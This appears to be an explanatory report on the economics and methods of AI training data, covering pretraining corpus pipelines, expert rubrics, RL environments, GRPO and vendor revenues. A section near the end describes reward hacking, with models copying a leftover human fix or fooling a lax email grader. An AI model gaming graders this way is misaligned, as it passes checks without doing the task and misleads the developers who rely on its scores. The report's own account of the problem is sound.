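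cost = number of words ÷ 1,800 × $3.85

By this formula, Llama 2's two trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, would cost $3.2 billion. Across 64 models, the estimated cost of the data was at least ten times the cost of training, and for GPT-4 it was 300 times. Developers have paid far less, because they took most of the text from the web for almost nothing. The estimate is more useful as an indication of what they might owe if courts or lawmakers ever require payment.

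Developers pay for newer kinds of data. Depue puts spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year. Barber and Denain found that an RL environment costs four to five times as much when the seller agrees not to sell it to anyone else. A buyer who pays that premium to keep the environment from rivals would lose the benefit by publishing it.

Publishing a dataset can also bring lawsuits. Netflix replaced the names in its contest data with numbers, but two researchers identified some subscribers by matching their ratings with public reviews. Class actions and a federal inquiry followed, and Netflix canceled a planned second contest. Language-model developers face copyright suits from newspapers, authors and music publishers, and publishing a training corpus would let any writer check whether it includes their work.

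These pressures affect some kinds of data more than others.

| Asset | What it is | Who can obtain it | Why it stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web corpus | Public pages, cleaned and selected | Anyone can start from Common Crawl, but few can filter at full scale | Copyright claims; rivals could reuse the selection |
| Licensed and scanned works | News archives, journals, forum posts, books | Companies that can pay for them | Contracts and copyright |
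| Expert-written examples | Answers, reasoning and scoring guides from professionals | Companies with large budgets, often through suppliers | Cost; reveals which skills a developer is working on |
| RL environments | Simulated workplaces with tasks and graders | Developers that build or buy them, some later at a discount | Exclusive deals; rivals could train on them |
| User records | Conversations, agent sessions and feedback | Companies with popular products | Privacy; competitive value |
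| Business records | Accounts, legal drafts, internal procedures | The firms that own them and their chosen partners | Confidentiality |
| Output of unreleased models | Text and worked solutions from a model kept in-house | That model's developer | Rivals could train on it |

A new company with enough money could get web text, licensed works, expert examples and environments, but it could not easily buy a competitor's user records or the output of a model the competitor never releases. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert identifies real use of coding agents, and the feedback it brings, as the first clear technical area where closed developers could dominate. Von Werra thinks the lasting advantage lies in models that developers keep in-house and can use to generate training data for the smaller models they sell.

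### What should happen if the view is right

The view leads to several predictions:

- **Private data should beat public data in a fair test.** With the same compute and network design, a model trained on a leading company's data should clearly outperform one trained on the best public corpus.
- **The gap should vary by field.** Open-weight models should come close in coding and mathematics, and trail by more in law, accounting and healthcare. An equal gap everywhere would suggest that compute or general method matters more.
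- **Companies' models should grow apart.** Each should be strongest where its developer has collected the most exclusive data.
- **Spending on data should keep rising.** Depue forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. Rapid improvement on flat or falling data budgets would count against him. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) doubts a related claim, that the need to collect data on every job would stop AI progress from accelerating.

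Supporters of the view disagree about whether rivals will catch up. Von Werra expects distillation, or training one model on another's output, to bring open and closed models to roughly the same level. Patel even takes quick catch-up as evidence that data drives progress, since a model's paid interface lets a rival copy its answers but not its developer's training methods. Depue expects data to be a "major moat", and Lambert still expected in April that the American closed developers would clearly pull ahead. A persistently small gap would therefore be evidence against Depue's and Lambert's predictions, but data could still be the main source of progress.

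## How a pretraining corpus is made

Anyone can download Common Crawl, so developers' pretraining corpora differ mostly in what they add to it and how they clean it. The leading companies publish little about that work, but several open projects document theirs in detail. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, DCLM, in which all entrants get the same web text and training program and compete only on choosing the data. The team's own entry is DCLM-Baseline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's current corpus.

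The table gives what remained of FineWeb and of the web part of Dolma 3 after each step.

| Step | FineWeb | Dolma 3, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | 96 crawls | 252.6 billion documents |
| Language and rule filters | 36 trillion tokens | 38.8 billion |
| Deduplication | 20 trillion | 9.7 billion |
| More rules | 15 trillion | – |
| Selection by quality | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) | 3.15 billion |

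About one in 80 of the pages that the Allen Institute started with ended up in its training mix.

The teams settled many of their choices by *ablation*, which means training small models that differ in one processing step and comparing their scores. Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, or on 350 billion when an effect was too small to show up with 28 billion. Training more than 70 of these models took about 80,000 hours on H100 processors. Small models are a fair guide to somewhat larger ones. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They could not afford to test larger models, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

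### Obtaining the raw material

The starting pool for DCLM contains everything Common Crawl collected before 2023, which is 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls up to the end of 2024. The 20.7-trillion-token corpus in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes crawls up to October 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, which takes money and expertise. The Allen Institute ran a smaller one for academic PDFs. It identified itself, followed robots.txt (a file in which site owners list what crawlers may fetch) and stayed outside paywalls. It collected 238 million documents. Text extraction and language checks reduced the set to 160 million, deduplication to 156 million, the removal of private documents such as bank statements to 148 million, and a last set of rules to 108 million, which contain 972 billion tokens.

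Some text is available only for a fee. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million. The companies did not publish how much text these deals cover, so outsiders cannot calculate a price per token. Later that year, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal to license their books to an AI company for three years at a reported $5,000 per title, half of it for the author. If a book has 100,000 words, a trillion tokens at that price would cost about $37.5 billion. That is more than 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of the cost of paying people the minimum wage to write that much text.

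Printed copies are far cheaper. In June 2025 William Alsup, the US judge in a copyright suit against Anthropic, said the company had spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

The public learned about the scanning from the court case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish how much text they take from each source.

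### From web page to usable text

Common Crawl distributes each page as raw HTML and as ready-made plain text, which is full of menus and other boilerplate. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens from each version. Their main score averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7. Those trained on text extracted from the HTML with two open-source programs scored 24.1 for Resiliparse and 24.5 for Trafilatura. Resiliparse runs about eight times faster than Trafilatura. The Allen Institute uses Resiliparse for Dolma 3, and *CORTEX* (2026) also uses it. Several older public corpora, including C4 and the first Dolma, were built on the ready-made text, which may partly explain why models trained on them do worse.

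The next step applies filters that need little or no judgment about meaning. A typical pipeline drops addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, uses a small classifier to identify the language, and removes pages that are very short, very repetitive or full of symbols. DeepMind published many of the usual rules in its Gopher paper in 2021, and the pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) still includes them. In Dolma 3, such filters removed 84.6% of the documents, partly because the corpus is in English and much of the web is not.

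The thresholds in such rules used to come from looking at samples. Penedo and colleagues worked more systematically. They took a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl, computed more than 50 statistics on each, and looked for values that were common only in the worse one. This produced 16 candidate rules, and they kept the three that helped most in ablations:

- remove pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens)
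- remove pages where at least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines (12.5%)
- remove pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%)

Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. An older rule from C4, which deletes every line without closing punctuation, had also worked well, but it removed about 30% of the tokens by itself.

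### Removing duplicates

The same text often appears on many sites, and crawlers fetch the same page repeatedly. Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document and deletes any document whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. In Dolma 3, this step removed 67% of the documents left after earlier steps.

Finding copies that differ only in a header or a date requires a fuzzier method, usually *MinHash*. FineWeb's version breaks each document into all its overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined.

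Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long. Instead, the program uses a hash function to turn each run into a number that looks random, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every distinct run in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the documents' smallest numbers match only if the run that produces it is in both. The chance of a match is therefore s, the fraction of distinct runs that appear in both documents.

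The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into b bands of r numbers each. It treats two documents as duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band. All the numbers in a given band agree with probability sʳ, so the chance of catching the pair is

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. For two documents that are 75% alike, a given band matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance that all 14 bands fail to match is 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the program catches the pair about 77% of the time. RefinedWeb, a corpus from 2023, used 450 bands of 20, and the formula gives a much sharper cutoff for it:

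| Similarity | Caught with 14 bands of 8 | Caught with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 56% | 30% |
| 75% | 77% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 85% | 98.8% | almost 100% |

The sharper version needs 9,000 numbers per document instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues accepted some mistakes near the threshold in order to use fewer numbers. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, uses the same 14 bands of 8.

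Deciding how widely to look for duplicates is harder. Penedo and colleagues first compared all 96 crawls with one another, starting from the newest, and kept only the latest copy of any page found in several crawls. This left 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them did hardly better than one trained with no deduplication. To find out why, they examined the 2013 crawl, from which the process had deleted about 90% of the text. They removed duplicates within the deleted text and trained a model on the rest of it, and this model beat one trained on the text the process had kept. The kept pages had no copy in any later crawl, and many were advertisements or lists of keywords. Deduplicating each crawl separately kept 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models.

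A page that people keep online or copy elsewhere is more likely to be worth reading, and later projects use this in different ways. *K2-V2* (2025) repeats a web document three times in training if it had two to five copies, and up to ten times if it had more than 1,000. The Allen Institute removes duplicates across all its crawls, then repeats the pages its quality classifier rates highest. It also removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more inside documents, which cut another 14% of the text.

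Overlap between collections can be large. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus from 71 collections of archived Portuguese pages. Removing duplicates within each collection left 176 billion tokens, and later processing, mainly removing overlap between collections, cut that to 41 billion. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu and did not remove the near-duplicates between them.

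In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that it had used MinHash to deduplicate GPT-3's training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, mention deduplication but not the method, the settings or how much text it removed.

### Teaching a program to recognize good text

After rule-based filtering and deduplication, the corpus still contains a lot of fluent but empty writing, so most developers now train a *quality classifier* to find the better pages. Li and colleagues trained a simple program called fastText on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The program learned which words and word pairs were typical of the good text, then scored every page in the pool. The team kept the top 10%.

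With 1.4-billion-parameter models, this raised the main score from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6. Ranking pages by the links that point to them gave 26.1, which is worse than no quality filter.

The choice of positive examples matters a good deal. Li and colleagues tried four sets, each time training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens:

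| Positive examples | Main score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| A mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The winning set of training examples combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of requests and answers, with popular posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. A classifier trained on this set selects pages that explain something, rather than the encyclopedia-like pages that one trained on Wikipedia would select. Explanations are also closer to the format of many benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from selecting text that resembles the tests. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the gain, because the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 51.8% to 52.7% when the team deleted passages that overlapped with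 the exam.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. They kept only pages with a predicted rating of at least 3, which removed about 91% of FineWeb. A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of the remaining text scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for unfiltered FineWeb.

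The filter had drawbacks that these tests do not measure. FineWeb-Edu has relatively less text about business, finance and law, which are among the fields where developers now want their models to improve. Models trained on it are also worse at predicting informal writing. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 247 to 575 for tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 for tweets in white Americans' English.

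Some developers limit their use of classifiers for this reason. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus cleaned mostly with rules, to avoid introducing another model's biases, with classifiers used only where rules fail. Rules may work nearly as well in some fields. *DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on computer code, using a 3-billion-parameter model and 500 billion tokens. The model-based filter raised the score on one basic programming test from 42.4 to 45.8 but barely changed the scores on two others.

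OpenAI revealed GPT-3's positive examples in 2020, so Li and colleagues could imitate them. Meta and Microsoft later disclosed that they had used language models to help select educational text for Llama 3 and Phi-3, but released neither corpus.

### Mixture weights and repetition

A developer then has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Allen Institute published its answer for Dolma 3 in a table much like the one for GPT-3:

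| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average passes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 | 0.04% |

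OpenAI had set GPT-3's shares by judgment, but the Allen Institute worked out most of its own from experiments with very small models:

1. **Train many small models.** Each has 30 million parameters, learns from 3 billion tokens and gets a different random mixture. The institute trains about five models for each category of text.
2. **Fit a formula for each task.** A regression uses the small models' results to predict how well any mixture would do on that task. The measure is bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts the right answers better.
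3. **Search for the best mixture.** A program looks for the shares with the lowest predicted average.

In symbols, if pⱼ is the share of source j and fᵢ(p) is the predicted result on task i, the program minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(p), subject to pⱼ × D ≤ k × Nⱼ

where n is the number of tasks, D is the length of the training run in tokens, Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from source j, and k is the most times the developer will repeat it. For the mathematical web pages, with k = 7, the share can be at most 7 × 34.1 billion ÷ 5.93 trillion, or 4.0%.

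The institute kept adding sources during this work. Each time, it froze the shares it had already found, treated that mixture as a single source, and searched only over the new sources.

The institute tested its new mixture of web topics, which contains much more science and software, on a 1-billion-parameter model. The mixture improved bits per byte by 0.056 on average across 54 tasks. Thirteen tasks got worse, none by more than 0.035. When the institute changed the tasks to emphasize mathematics, code or general questions, the search returned a different mixture each time. The best mixture therefore depends on what a developer decides to measure. The method also involves a lot of guesswork. *Olmix* (2026), which describes it more fully, notes that earlier papers rarely explained how many small models they trained. Those models ranged from 1 million parameters to the size of the final model.

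Adding reputable sources does not always help. Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, code, research papers and Stack Exchange posts. The trained model's score rose from 23.7 to 25.9 with C4, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 with the well-filtered DCLM-Baseline. Their tests mostly covered language and general knowledge, though, and they still added code and mathematics to the training data for their largest model.

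Developers can get more out of a small source by repeating it. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian model trained on about two passes through its data, and cites earlier work showing that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes. The Allen Institute allows up to seven passes for its best web pages. When selecting 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, the institute got better models by including the top 5% several times and filling the rest with single copies of other pages than by taking the best quarter once.

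Developers of open-weight models share little of this reasoning. Qin and colleagues compared several developers' publications and found that Meta (for Llama 3) and Alibaba (for Qwen3) had not explained why they chose their data mixtures, or released their pretraining ablations or failed experiments. A competitor who knew only the final mixture would not know which alternatives had failed.

### Rewriting by models

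Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite part of the corpus. Qin and colleagues tested this on mathematical web text by having Alibaba's Qwen3-235B remove clutter and put each page's reasoning in order without changing its meaning. They then trained their 3-billion-parameter model for 500 billion tokens with either the original or the rewritten pages.

| Test | Original text | Rewritten text |
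|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 38.0 | 45.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| Average, general knowledge | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| Average, all tests | 47.3 | 47.8 |

The gain is large for hard mathematics and small elsewhere. Qwen3-235B is much better at mathematics than the model in the experiment, so some of the improvement may come from reasoning that Qwen3-235B added while cleaning the data.

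Some kinds of rewriting make training data worse. The Allen Institute tested synthetic text from Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus in which a model had rewritten web pages in five formats. In its usual test, the institute trains a partly trained model on 10 billion more tokens, half from the new dataset and half from the web, and compares it with one trained on 10 billion more tokens of web text alone. Question-and-answer pairs raised scores on two groups of tasks by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The other four formats, which included condensed versions and lists of extracted facts, did worse than natural text, and the institute left them out.

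Even useful synthetic data can weaken other skills. Qin and colleagues varied the share of question-and-answer text in the later part of training from 10% to 100%. Programming scores improved up to a 30% share and then collapsed, while science scores kept rising. About 80% of the questions were scientific, so the team suspects that the model saw the same few programming questions too often. After training the same model on a trillion tokens of a balanced mixture with 30% questions, the team could raise the share to 70% without any collapse. The model's average score then reached 49.8, compared with 46.9 for a run that stayed at 30%.

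Licenses affect this step too. SwallowMath, a public dataset, had done well in the Allen Institute's tests, but its makers had produced it with Llama, and Meta's license restricts the use of Llama's output. The institute gave Qwen3 the same instructions and got 5.6 billion tokens it could release. It also generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 problems in the training split of the MATH benchmark.

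OpenAI and Anthropic also use synthetic data. The training-data passages in their system cards give no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the corpus for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 is synthetic.

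## How developers buy and build post-training data

Every developer can start pretraining with Common Crawl, but there is no public archive of graded office work for post-training. Developers have to build most reinforcement learning (RL) tasks from scratch (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*). They have three main sources of post-training data: professionals who write example answers and scoring guides, RL environments, and records of people using software.

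### Experts and rubrics

An expert can supply a finished piece of work, such as a contract with a lawyer's corrections and the reasons for them, and the developer uses it for supervised fine-tuning. An expert can also write a *rubric*, a list of conditions that a good answer has to meet. The model writes answers, a grader scores them against the rubric, and the developer uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

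Rubrics are useful where no simple program can tell good work from bad. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, compares two tasks. In one, a model enters invoices in an expense system, and a program can check the dates and amounts. In the other, a manager writes only, "I want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone, please arrange it." The model has to work out from messages and calendars who the person is and when both are free, and whether the trip is well planned depends partly on what those two people think of it. Experts break that judgment into a rubric of separate conditions, sometimes 40 or 50 and occasionally more than 100.

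A language model often does the grading. If mⱼ is 1 when an answer meets condition j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that condition, a typical score is

score = Σ wⱼmⱼ / Σ wⱼ

UniPat, a Chinese data company, has built a set of 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases, each with about 22 conditions for an answer to meet. If the conditions had equal weight, an answer that met 15 of 22 would score 0.68.

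Most developers find these experts through vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake. Kourabi and Patel report that contracts usually last at least three months, and that the experts design tasks, write solutions, decide what earns points and sometimes grade the model's work. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that data workers used to sort spam and mark stop signs in photographs. Mercor now recruits MIT and Harvard PhDs and mathematics olympiad medalists. One Chinese team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite strong in a narrow field.

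Some vendors use software to get more data from the experts' time. Snorkel AI has experts write rules, uses a program to apply them to many records, and then adds synthetic data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center to find patients with HER2-positive disease. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labeled by hand. The final model classified 93% of cases correctly. This method works best when experts can express their judgment as rules, which is much harder for a task like the Shanghai trip.

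### Inside a coding environment

Suppose someone reports that a Python program crashes when it opens an empty file. A vendor can turn this into an RL environment by packaging the code, as it stood just before a programmer fixed the bug, with an operating system and the software it needs. Training then goes through four steps:

1. **The task.** The model gets a written request to fix the crash.
2. **The actions.** The model can read and edit files, search the code and run commands, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next.
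3. **The grader.** When the model finishes, a program runs the repository's tests. The tests that failed because of the bug now have to pass, and those that passed before still have to pass. The reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.
4. **The update.** After many attempts, the training program changes the model's parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely.

Developers can automate much of the work of building coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 GitHub repositories. The project kept changes that programmers had accepted, that fixed a clearly described problem, and that added or altered tests. A language model then wrote installation instructions for each one, and a program ran the tests with and without the human fix. The program kept a task only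 if at least one test failed without the fix, and the fix made every failing test pass without breaking anything else. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every 20 pull requests.

A second project, SWE-smith, creates more tasks by adding bugs to working code. It prompts a model to insert subtle errors, swaps the branches of an if-statement or deletes a loop, undoes past improvements, and combines several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail.

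Both methods also work on private code. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups partly for their repositories, but they name no examples. Public code can still supply many training tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

### Why a task must be neither too easy nor too hard

In a common version of the update step, the model attempts the same task many times and the training program compares the results. DeepSeek published this method in 2024 under the name *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

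Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all attempts in the group. The program raises the probability of the tokens the model produced in an attempt if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, up to a limit.

With 64 attempts and a reward of 0 or 1, the advantages are:

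| Successful attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 64 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 64 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 32 of 64 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 45 of 64 | +0.65 | −1.54 |
| 64 of 64 | 0 | – |

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the mean and the top of the fraction is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The developer has paid to run 64 attempts, but the model has learned nothing about which actions work better.

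A hard task can still be useful if the model occasionally succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts and about 92% in 128. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance in 64 attempts is only 6%.

The developers and vendors that Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI use similar limits in practice. Several wanted the model to solve a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so vendors sometimes ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer.

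One interviewee recommended mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can help the model start solving the hardest. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The model can still learn from the task at that point, because nearly every group of 64 attempts includes failures, but harder tasks are a better use of the compute.

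Rubrics partly avoid the problem, because two failed attempts can still earn different scores. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If all 64 answers score close to 0.5 and vary only because the grader is inconsistent, the formula turns that noise into advantages as large as those for real successes and failures.

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning because a model can learn from a single good attempt. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer it because reinforcement learning is hard to run at scale. The leaders also save successful attempts from reinforcement learning and use them as examples in mid-training, so a single environment can supply data for several stages of training.

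### When the model games the grader

Barber and Denain's interviewees cited *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task, more consistently than any other quality problem. In a badly prepared coding environment, for example, the repository may still contain later commits, including the human fix, which the model can copy. In an environment for office tasks, a grader might check only that an email was sent, and give full marks to a model that wrote to the wrong person or forgot the attachment.

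The advantage formula makes this worse. If 63 honest attempts fail and one cheats successfully, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 7.94, the highest possible in a group of 64, which makes the model more likely to cheat in the next round. The interviewees said models had become better behaved over the previous year, but vendors still had to revise each grader many times to close such loopholes.

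One researcher complained that many vendors of simulated software have AI quickly write website copies that are too buggy to be useful. Other vendors deliver recordings of one correct way through a task, which cannot show what happens if the model tries something else. A good simulation has to respond to any reasonable action, reset after each attempt, and keep thousands of simultaneous attempts from interfering with one another.

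Large orders are also hard to supervise. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming examples at 50 yuan (about $7) each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, and the next firm at 12 to 15. The students who did the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per example. Buyers checked only 3 to 5% of deliveries, so contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts. Buyers have responded by running ablations on each vendor's data and blacklisting vendors whose data does not help.

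### What a task costs, and what it costs to use

Barber and Denain collected these prices in January 2026:

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | $300,000 to $500,000, or often more than $1 million a quarter |

Most of these figures come from a few people who buy or sell environments, and the website price comes from SemiAnalysis. Exclusive deals cost several times as much.

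The price of a copy matters less if a developer can use it for many tasks. One simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, and a $300,000 copy used for 300 of them adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Coding environments often contain only one task, but they are fairly cheap to set up. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars.

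A developer buys a task once but pays for computing power every time a model attempts it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that cost a year ahead. They run Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, so they have an interest in persuading developers to pay more for tasks. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each and a price of $15 per million tokens, which is what xAI charged at the time for output from its Grok 4 model:

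64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. The same calculation gives about $500 for August 2025, assuming a typical attempt then took about 100,000 tokens.

The estimate uses retail prices, which reflect the revenue a developer gives up if it could have sold the computing power to customers. A developer with idle processors gives up far less. The number of attempts, their length and the number of runs are also assumptions, and the estimate is proportional to each.

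Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to save money on a task and then spend $2,400 of compute on it. Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, so the total with compute is between $2,600 and $4,400. A $2,000 task is therefore the better buy if $200 tasks are useful less than 59% as often (2,600 ÷ 4,400). If compute costs only $500, that threshold drops to 28%, which makes the cheaper tasks much easier to justify.

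Developers can also stop using a bad task early. If all 64 attempts fail in the first run, the developer has lost $480 of compute and can save the other $1,920. That weakens the case against cheap tasks, at least if their only flaw is that they are impossible or too easy. A task whose grader the model can fool is more dangerous, because its scores may look normal while the model learns to cheat.

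In August 2025, Mechanize predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still below that.

### Records of people at work

Companies with popular products can record real work directly instead of relying on experts and environments to imitate it. A coding assistant's logs contain the programmer's request, the assistant's changes, the errors that followed and the programmer's corrections. The company can turn these into new tasks, or use the corrections to judge which responses were good.

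The largest developers allow themselves to train on much of the conversation and file data in personal accounts unless the customer opts out. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users opt out since 2023. Anthropic did not train on most consumer conversations until August 2025, when it announced new terms that allowed training on chats and coding sessions unless users opted out. It could keep the data of users who did not opt out for up to five years. The same month, Google announced that it would use a sample of the files people uploaded to its Gemini app unless they opted out. All three companies excluded business customers' data by default. The most detailed records of office work are in business accounts, which helps explain why developers pay for simulated offices.

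The code editor Cursor trained one of its models on its own usage data. The model, called Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or reject. In a September 2025 blog post, Cursor explained the method with a simple example: an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is

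0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor could release a new version and collect enough user reactions for the next update within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

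A competitor could copy this method from the blog post but would need a similar number of users to get the data. Cursor also didn't have to pay anyone to grade the suggestions. But programmers sometimes accept bad code, so a model can earn a high reward for suggestions that only look right.

Google has an unusual opportunity to build post-training data because it owns Docs, Sheets and Slides and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has held Google back more than technology has.

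Companies without a popular product can buy records of user activity and work tasks. 硅星人Pro found that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. A friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable app to stop making products and sell data. The vendor Humanlaya looks for the archives of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak, and vendors then rebuild the links between emails, chats and work orders in a simulation. Such records rarely include employees' reasons for what they did, so vendors still hire experts to add them.

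### What the vendors earn and the developers spend

Reliable figures are scarce because the main vendors are private companies. The table distinguishes between figures from regulatory filings, company announcements and reports by others.

| Company | Figure | Period | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in revenue | First half of 2026 | Press report on a financial document |
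| Mercor | $20 billion valuation | November 2026 | Company announcement |
| Surge | About $1.2 billion in revenue | 2024 | Press interview with the founder |
| Scale | More than $1.4 billion in revenue | 2024 | Analysts' estimate |
| Snorkel | $3.5 billion valuation | September 2026 | Press report |
| Anthropic | $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | Regulatory filing |

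Mercor's revenue figure comes from The Information, as summarized by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, who received about $410 million for the half-year. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

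When a company has so few customers, losing one can hurt. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March. Mercor is now trying to sell to ordinary businesses as well. Its chief executive, Foody, announced a $750 million funding round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) and said the company had more than five million experts in its network. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which spent two years making copies of hundreds of business applications. Foody had personally backed Deeptune before the purchase, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

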